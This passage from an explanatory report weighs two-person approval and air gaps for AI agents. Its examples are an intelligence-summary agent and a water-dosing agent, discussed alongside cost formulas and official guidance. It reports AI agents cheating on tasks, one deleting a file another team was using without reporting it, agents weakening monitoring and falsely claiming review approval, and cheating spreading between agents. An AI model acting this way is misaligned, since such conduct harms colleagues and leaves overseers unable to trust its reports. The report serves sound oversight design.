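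A plant can more safely hold fewer actions for approval by limiting the harm the exempt ones can do. If the pumps physically can't exceed a safe dose and the grant covers only small changes within that range, a bad request that skips approval does little damage. A risk score can then help order the queue so that approvers see the most worrying requests first.

An AI reviewer adds little delay, because it works while the human approvers are still getting to the request. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that the first AI review of a change typically began within 1 to 5 minutes. GitHub's Copilot took longer, a median of 17.7 minutes, but this is still less than the 42 minutes that two people would take at 8 requests an hour.

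### Equipment and people behind the gap

An isolated network needs its own processors, and the best downloadable models need many of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Song, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Costs 2.8 Times Less per Task Than Opus 5.5, but Is Slow and Long-Winded*, title translated from Korean). The model uses only some of its parameters for each word, but all of them must be in memory. By the formula given earlier, they take up 5,600 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 1,400 at 4 bits. If one processor holds 192 gigabytes, the full version needs at least 30 processors and the compressed version at least eight. Agent A needs additional memory for the documents it is reading and for analysts using it at the same time.

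The agency also needs spare equipment because it has to test each new model on a separate machine and can't rent more capacity for a busy week. A hosted service shares its processors among customers in many time zones. If agent A's analysts work 50 hours a week, the agency's processors sit idle for the other 118 hours unless it runs other jobs on them overnight.

For comparison, Song reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro cost an average of $2.11 per task in tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. At that price, agent A's 200 summaries a day would cost about $154,000 a year on a hosted service. A summary may cost more or less than a test task, but the total is roughly what an American employer might spend on one experienced engineer. An agency that buys its own processors and hires people to run them will almost certainly pay more. Each extra million dollars a year adds about $14 to the cost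 of every summary, which may be a small price if a leak could expose an informant.

Staffing is likely to be the harder part. Suppose agent A's network needs two administrators during office hours and one person watching for intrusions at all times. That takes 2 + 4.2 = 6.2 people before leave, not counting the approvers or the clerks who carry data in. They all need security clearances. When one resigns, a new employee can't take over until a background investigation is complete. A utility that isolates agent B faces fewer clearance requirements but still needs people who understand both control systems and AI models.

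### Older models and late updates

An agency that uses downloadable (open-weight) models starts out behind the best publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of each leading open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, which is the more relevant figure for an agency that won't run a Chinese model on secret data.

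Other measurements show similar or longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research organization, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Public questions may have been in the models' training data, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on an agency's own files.

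The agency then adds its own delay. Raschka's figure for Kimi's lag was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December, because a model that doesn't change falls a day further behind each day. Suppose testing and security accreditation (official permission to handle secret data) take 120 days, and the agency replaces its model once a year. If each new model has the same lag at release as the last, the results are as follows.

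| Model | Days behind at release | Days behind when installed | Average over the year in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model delivered on release day | 0 | 120 | About 10 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 | 184 | About 12 months |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 | 295 | About 16 months |

Closed models that Google, Microsoft and others install on isolated networks can therefore narrow the gap by two to six months if the maker delivers them promptly. But the 120 days of testing and the yearly replacement account for about 10 months of the gap in every row. Replacing the model every three months instead would shorten the gap by about four and a half months, but would require testing four models a year.

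How much a lag of some months worsens the work depends on the task. An older model may read chlorine sensors as well as a new one, but a year may make a large difference to agent A when it has to connect facts from thousands of files. A weaker agent also makes more work for its approvers. If it proposes twice as many bad actions and the approvers miss the same share of them, twice as many get through.

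Late security updates are a different problem, because a published fix reveals the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned fixes from six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. An isolated network usually receives updates even later. If the agency imports fixes once a month and tests them for two weeks, a new fix takes about 29 days on average to arrive. Until then, anyone who gets a malicious file across the gap can use the flaw.

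Importing fixes by USB drive every day would shorten that period but mean more drives crossing the gap. A one-way inward link is better for frequent updates.

### Lost tools and outside help

Without web search, agent A can't look up a ship's new owner or the meaning of an unfamiliar abbreviation. Suppose one summary in four needs such a fact, and an analyst takes 10 minutes to find it on an unclassified machine and bring it across. With 200 summaries a day, that is 500 minutes, or more than a full working day for one person. The agency can save some of this time by regularly importing reference works and shipping registers. Going without web search also has a security benefit, since searching for an obscure vessel would reveal the agency's interest in it to outsiders.

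Agent B loses much less capability if the plant isolates the pumps and leaves the agent outside, as in the design with an outward one-way link. The agent can then use a hosted model and current weather forecasts. However, two people have to spend time entering each approved dose by hand, and outsiders can more easily send the agent misleading text.

An air gap also cuts the agent off from its maker's security staff. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI deactivated the prototype model involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. A company can do that quickly on its own machines, but if it discovers that a model on an agency's air-gapped network is dangerous, it can only warn the agency and wait for it to act. It also can't compare the agent's behaviour with that of other customers' agents, so it might miss an attack that looks harmless in any one place.

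The agency can replace part of this help. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own security team and agents, and had begun reconstructing it with its own open-source models by the time OpenAI's staff contacted it. Agent A's agency could investigate the same way on its isolated network if it has installed a second model for investigations and trained staff to use it before an incident.

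## Which operations justify one measure, both or neither

For the same delay and spending on salaries, these measures add a lot of protection to some operations and hardly any to others. Official guidance helps in deciding which operations justify them, but leaves most of that decision to whoever runs the agent.

### What authorities ask for

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but it also covers riskier actions. It recommends approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from both the agents and a person for high-stakes ones.

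The two pieces of advice are compatible, because an agent with a harmless job may still propose a dangerous step, such as deleting the only copy of a record while tidying up storage. The agencies want a person to approve steps such as system resets, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. Approval by one person and several agents is weaker than approval by two people, because agents that run the same model tend to fail together.

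NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lists dual authorization as control AC-3(2) and leaves each organization to specify which actions need two approvals. Its contents also list dual authorization under audit log protection and system changes. For agent B, those entries would cover the gateway's log and rules, and both belong at the top of the plant's list.

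Revision 4 of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2013) gave emergencies a blanket exemption from dual authorization. In the text Tenable reproduces, organizations "do not require dual authorization mechanisms when immediate responses are necessary" for public and environmental safety. Revision 5, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, only calls for organizations to consider the risk of using dual authorization in such cases. An organization can therefore keep the second approval for some urgent actions if it has considered the effects of the delay. This suits agents better, because an attacker who controls an agent can make any request look urgent. Revision 5 also mentions insider threats and suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder.

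Another NIST publication, SP 800-172, sets requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information, which law or government policy requires people to safeguard even though it is not secret. Requirement 3.1.1e calls for dual authorization for critical or sensitive operations that affect this information, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*. The Art of Service matches it to a payment card industry rule that requires split knowledge and dual control when people handle encryption keys manually.

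Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a narrow two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a wanted person's face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exceptions could cover much of the systems' actual use.

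The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed it to December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Joinble's *EU Digital Omnibus* gives the exact day as 2 December. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

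The AI Act would not cover agent A if the agency used it only for national security. A European version of agent B might count as high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of water. The plant would then need human oversight, but not necessarily by two people. Using an open-source model would not remove this requirement, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems excludes high-risk ones, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

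*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from five other countries, covers AI in the computers that run physical equipment, such as the machinery in industrial plants. It warns that AI can bypass safety processes and that a model of an industrial process can drift over time. If agent B and its approvers' screen both relied on a model that no longer matched the plant, both approvers could make the same mistake. The last of the four principles, as CISO Insights' *Secure by Design* summarizes them, is to build in oversight and failsafe practices.

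Only some of these texts are binding. The AI Act is law, but its two-person rule covers biometric matches, not agents in general. In the United States, the Secretary of Commerce can make NIST's standards compulsory for federal systems, according to NIST's draft of Revision 4. But even an agency that has to apply AC-3(2) chooses which actions need two-person approval. A company must follow the SP 800-172 requirement if its government contract includes it. The guidance on agents and on industrial systems is advice. None of these texts requires both two-person approval and an air gap for an AI agent.

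### When a second approver is worth the cost

An organization that fills in its own list has to compare what a second approver costs with what the second approver prevents. Let b be the share of requests that are harmful and L the loss if a harmful request runs. One approver misses a share m₁ of harmful requests, and two approvers both miss a share m₂. The expected loss per request is then b × m₁ × L with one approver and b × m₂ × L with two. If the second approver adds a cost c to each request, the addition pays when

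b(m₁ − m₂)L > c.

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, one approver misses 10 percent of harmful requests, and two miss 2.3 percent, the figure for moderate dependence. If the second approval costs $50, the break-even loss is

L = 50 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.077) ≈ $6.5 million.

Below that loss, the second approver costs more than the harm prevented.

A cost of $50 per request is realistic for a plant with 40 requests a day. Staffing one extra approver seat around the clock takes 36 minutes of paid time per request, or about $50 if an approver costs the plant $83 an hour. At 8 requests an hour, the same seat takes 7.5 minutes and costs about $10 per request, so the break-even loss falls to about $1.3 million. The cost falls further if approvers do other work between requests.

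If each approver refuses 5 percent of good requests and their decisions are moderately dependent, adding a second approver blocks about another 4 percent. At $200 per wrongful refusal, this adds about $8 to c and raises the break-even loss to about $7.5 million.

The formula can give a misleading answer when approvers are careless. At any fixed level of dependence, m₁ − m₂ is largest when each approver misses half of the harmful requests. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86 percent. Adding a second tester whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's would cut the miss rate by about 12 percentage points, compared with 7.7 in the example above. The second approver therefore seems more worthwhile here than in that example, even though the pair would still let through about three-quarters of the harmful requests.

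The plant therefore also has to consider the expected loss that remains, b × m₂ × L. With a possible loss of $6.5 million, that remaining loss is about $15 per request for the careful pair and almost $500 for the careless one. If the agent saves less per request than the remaining loss plus the cost of its approvers, the plant is better off without the agent.

### How uncertain the share of harmful requests is

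The break-even loss depends heavily on b, which nobody knows well. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. In its test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

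*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a cheating rate of 62.8 percent. In one scenario, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and never reported the deletion. The estimates for individual models are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8.

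These rates can't simply replace b. Gray Swan counts runs, and a run can contain many requests. Its scenarios also test for cheating, so they may contain more temptations to cheat than a plant's daily work. And much cheating does little damage. *Reward Hacking in the Wild*, a collection of 3,607 incidents that users reported publicly, rates about 41 percent as negligible and 3.4 percent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified and can't show how often incidents occur, but the ratings give a rough idea of how severity varies.

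The table applies three assumptions to GPT-6.2 Astra's score, with the same miss rates and the same cost of $50.

| Assumption | Harmful requests (b) | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each cheating run counts as one harmful request | 0.8% | $81,000 |
| Each run has 40 requests, and a cheating run has one harmful request | 0.02% | $3.2 million |
| As in the row above, but only 3.4% of the harmful requests do severe harm | 0.0007% | $95 million |

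The highest result is more than a thousand times the lowest, although all three start from the same test of the same model. Choosing Gemini 3.8 Flash instead would multiply b by 78.

Isolation can also raise b. Faisal reports that the four open-weight models in the test cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs, while closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places. If an agency moves agent A behind an air gap and can't get one of those closed models there, the agent may need more supervision than before.

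Evidence from real work is also inconsistent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organization Transluce, used an AI judge to search real coding sessions for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The judge found severe cases in 1.9 percent of 4,990 sessions from a public collection, but in none of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own staff. The two groups differed in their users, tasks and models, and any of these could explain the gap. The true rate in the staff sessions could still plausibly be as high as 0.08 percent.

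The rate can also change while an agent is in use. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. If a plant ran many agents that could see one another's work, b could rise more than twentyfold without any change to the model.

L also varies. Britain's AI Security Institute treats its measurements of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. It also warns that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect, which would also raise m₁ and m₂.

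The plant could measure b itself by having agent B make proposals for some months without carrying them out, while chemists check every one. But 3,000 proposals without a bad one would show only that b is probably below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean proposals, or two years at 40 a day, and the plant would probably have replaced the model by then.

Running the test with a low and a high estimate of b is more practical. If a second approver is justified at both estimates, the plant should add one. If a second approver is justified at neither and nobody could get hurt, one approver is enough. Otherwise, the decision depends on factors the formula leaves out.

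A history of harmless requests is weak evidence about the risk of a deliberate attack. An insider waits for a suitable moment rather than sending harmful requests at a steady rate, and writes the request so that an approver will miss the harm.

### Harms that money measures badly

US regulators have commonly valued preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that value, an action that would probably kill someone if it went wrong justifies a second approver under the original estimate of b. But under the formula, a 1 in 10 chance of one death is as bad as a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, because both come to 0.1 expected deaths. Many people would accept the first risk in a dangerous trade but refuse the second for a town's drinking water.

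The costs and risks also fall on different people. The water plant pays the approvers, but the town's residents could be harmed if the water becomes unsafe to drink. A manager who counts only the plant's own losses will therefore choose too little protection.

L is often unknowable for secrets. An agency can't estimate the loss from exposing an informant's name, and it may learn about a leak years later or never. The loss can also grow later if an adversary combines several leaked details.

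The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend sorting an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The choice between two-person approval and an air gap also depends on urgency, which is a reason not to wait for two people, and secrecy, which is a reason to use an air gap. Severity and irreversibility are reasons to use both, although an air gap does not stop a harmful action that stays within the isolated system.

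### Agents A and B

Agent A handles the most secret material, and a leak can't be undone. Its summaries can almost always wait an hour, so an air gap around the whole agent is justified.

Two-person approval makes sense only for exporting summaries, installing a new model, and opening the few files whose exposure could get someone killed. Access rules and logs have to control the thousands of ordinary searches.

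An air gap costs roughly the same each year however many requests the agent makes, so it needs a different test. Let p₁ be the yearly chance of a serious breach without the gap, p₂ the chance with it, L the loss from a breach, and K the extra yearly cost. The gap is worth its cost when (p₁ − p₂)L > K. If it costs $2 million a year and lowers the chance from 2 percent to 1 percent, the break-even loss is $200 million. An intelligence agency could easily lose more than that in a breach. A company protecting customer records might do more good by spending the money on better access controls.

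Agent B is almost the reverse case. Its data is hardly secret, but a wrong dose can injure thousands of people, and nobody can recall the water once it reaches their taps. Two people should approve any dose outside the range that is safe in all conditions, while changes within that range can run under a standing grant signed by two people. The one-way link from the pumps provides enough isolation, and the agent can stay outside the control network.

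Many agents need neither measure. If the plant used another agent to draft its newsletter, an ordinary editor could correct a mistake before or after publication, and an attacker who read the draft would learn nothing sensitive. The newsletter agent would still need its own account, with no access to the pump controls.

### Emergency shutdowns

Suppose agent B detects ten times the normal amount of a treatment chemical in the outgoing water and proposes closing the outlet valve. The water reaches the first houses in 40 minutes. Two approvers working in parallel take 42 minutes on average during a storm, so their approval would come too late.

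The test can include the cost of waiting. If each minute of delay does $1,000 of harm and the second approver adds 12 minutes, c rises from $50 to $12,050, and the break-even loss exceeds $1.5 billion. Closing the valve by mistake would cost far less, so one operator should be able to close it alone. A simple automatic cut-off that reacts to the sensor and doesn't involve the agent would be better still.

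This reasoning applies to actions that move the plant toward a known safe state. An urgent request to triple the chlorine dose because of suspected contamination moves the plant away from one, and a mistake could poison people. The request should normally wait for two people to approve it, though it can go to the front of their queue. NIST's newer wording allows this distinction, while the older wording would have exempted both requests.

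Stopping is not always safe. If the outlet stays closed too long, hospitals and fire hydrants lose their supply, and falling pressure can let dirty water seep into the pipes. If the town's storage tanks hold enough for six hours, the plant could let one person close the valve for up to four, after which two people would have to agree on what to do next. Reopening the valve should also take two signatures, because the person who closed it may be under pressure to declare the problem solved.

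Revision 5 of NIST's catalogue has a separate entry for audited overrides of access controls, which is the right model for the single operator's action. The plant should count false alarms as well as real ones. An attacker who can't get a harmful dose approved may try to cause shutdowns instead, and repeated false alarms would also lead operators to ignore the alarm.

### Research that becomes secret midway

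Some work seems harmless at the start but turns out to be dangerous. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and have not disclosed their methods, the exact dates of discovery, or which algorithms are affected.

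An organization that isolates such research only after a discovery may be too late, because details may already be in chat messages, backups, a shared notebook or another agent's memory. Moving the main file to an isolated network doesn't remove these copies. The joint statement doesn't describe the networks the tests ran on, so outsiders can't judge whether the companies faced this problem.

Anyone with access to a model that has found a weakness can probably use it to find that weakness again. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. An agency whose model has found a weakness would have to control access to the model as strictly as access to the results.

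Isolating every research project from the start would prevent most of this but would be very expensive. Suppose 1 project in 200 produces a dangerous secret, an air gap lowers the chance that it leaks from 5 percent to 1 percent, and isolation costs $500,000 per project. The break-even loss is then

500,000 ÷ (0.005 × 0.04) = $2.5 billion.

A break in cryptography that banks and governments use could do enough damage to justify isolation, but a flaw in one company's billing program would not. Tests of whether a new model can break widely used cryptography should therefore begin on an isolated network, since finding a weakness is a foreseeable result.

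A freeze procedure is a reasonable compromise for projects where a dangerous result would be unexpected. Any researcher could start the freeze alone, since a mistaken one would delay work by only a few days. The gateway would then block outgoing data, preserve the logs and limit access to a short list of people. Lifting the freeze would take two approvals because a mistaken release may be permanent.

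The trigger for a freeze should be simple, such as any apparent weakness in a system that people currently use, because even well-informed officials can describe the same discovery very differently. On 2 December, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three US bodies including the NSA saw no immediate and widespread threat. Yet in its own notice that day, the NSA described the findings as a serious danger to the encryption of sensitive data. A researcher who has just seen the result can't be expected to rate it more precisely.

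Secrecy is also useful only for a limited time. The companies argue, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, isolation mainly gives defenders time to replace the weak cryptography. Both companies now plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they first expected. Two approvers who guard such a secret should therefore also decide whom to warn, since keeping it from the people who could fix the problem does harm.

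### Matching the measures to the operation

The table gives a starting point for the operations discussed so far. Local facts, such as how long the water takes to reach the first house, can change an answer.

| Operation | Deciding facts | Two-person approval | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a public newsletter | Easy to correct, nothing secret | No | No |
| Agent A searches secret files | Very secret, thousands of searches a day | Only for the most sensitive files | Air gap |
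| Agent A's summary leaves the network | Very secret, impossible to take back | Yes | Air gap |
| Agent B makes a small change within the safe range | Little possible harm | Only for the standing grant | One-way link from the pumps |
| Agent B proposes a dose outside the range | Could injure many people, impossible to take back | Yes | One-way link from the pumps |
| Emergency closure of the outlet | Minutes matter, safe for a few hours | Only to reopen or to stay closed longer | One-way link from the pumps |
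| Changing the gateway's rules or deleting its logs | One change can disable the other checks | Yes | Same as for the agent |
| Testing a new model on widely used cryptography | Results may suddenly become secret | Before any release | Air gap from the start |

Operations need both measures when they combine great secrecy with an action that nobody can take back, as agent A's exports do.

If an operation seems to fall between two rows, it often helps to split it. "Update the chlorine controls" might mean changing the colour of a screen or raising the maximum dose. Treating both as the same operation would either waste the approvers' time on the colour change or let a dangerous dose change through.

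### Cheaper alternatives

Instead of adding a second approver, an organization can reduce the number of harmful requests (b), the damage they do (L), or the share that a single approver misses (m₁). Each change weakens the case for adding one.

Narrower permissions can prevent harmful actions before a person has to judge them. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang told five leading models to cheat and then applied one fixed policy to their tool calls, which cut successful cheats by roughly 79 percent. Dang works for a security company, and the policy may work less well on other tests. For comparison, a second approver who is moderately dependent on the first cuts missed requests by 77 percent, from 10 percent to 2.3 percent. Once written, a policy costs almost nothing per request and, unlike a human approver, isn't subject to fatigue.

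If such a policy removed 79 percent of harmful requests before they reached the approvers, b would fall from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 48,000, and the break-even loss for a second approver would rise from $6.5 million to about $31 million. Organizations should narrow an agent's permissions before deciding whether to add a second approver. The remaining requests may be harder to judge than the blocked ones, so the plant should measure the approvers' miss rate again.

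Making an action reversible lowers L. Suppose an agent deletes duplicate files by moving them to a holding area for 30 days, and restoring a wrongly deleted file costs $500 in labor. At the miss rates used above, a second approver would prevent at most 0.077 × $500, or about $39, in losses per request. This is less than the $50 cost even if every request is harmful. The final deletion after 30 days is a separate action, and the agency can require two people to approve it if the files are valuable enough.

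Staging fails when somebody acts on the provisional result. A draft summary can be withdrawn while it stays in a folder, but not after an officer has read it and sent a patrol boat. Staging also fails if the agent can empty the holding area, so the account that performs final deletions must belong to the gateway.

One well-trained approver can sometimes match an ordinary pair. If training, a better screen and regular planted errors cut one person's miss rate from 10 percent to 2, that improvement of 8 percentage points is slightly more than the 7.7 gained by adding a second approver. At 40 requests a day and $50 per request, a second approver costs $730,000 a year, which would pay for a lot of training. A single approver also answers sooner than a pair and refuses fewer good requests.

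But training doesn't protect against an approver who takes a bribe, gives in to a threat or falls ill during the shift. A single trained approver may therefore suit agent B's medium-sized doses, where honest error is the main danger and the controls limit the harm. It would not suit agent A's exports, because people inside an intelligence agency have reasons to steal.

The remaining option is not to use an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering every way to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. A water plant can control chlorine for most of the year with a simple automatic controller. Engineers can test the controller exhaustively, and text in a supplier's manual can't influence it. To be worth using, Agent B would have to do something that the controller and the chemists can't, such as noticing a slow change across hundreds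 of sensors.

Even then, the plant could keep the agent away from dosing and have it report the change to a chemist, who would decide what to do and set the pumps by hand. This keeps much of the agent's benefit and leaves no agent request for two people to approve. But if the chemists start entering whatever number the agent suggests, the agent is controlling the dose again without a gateway.
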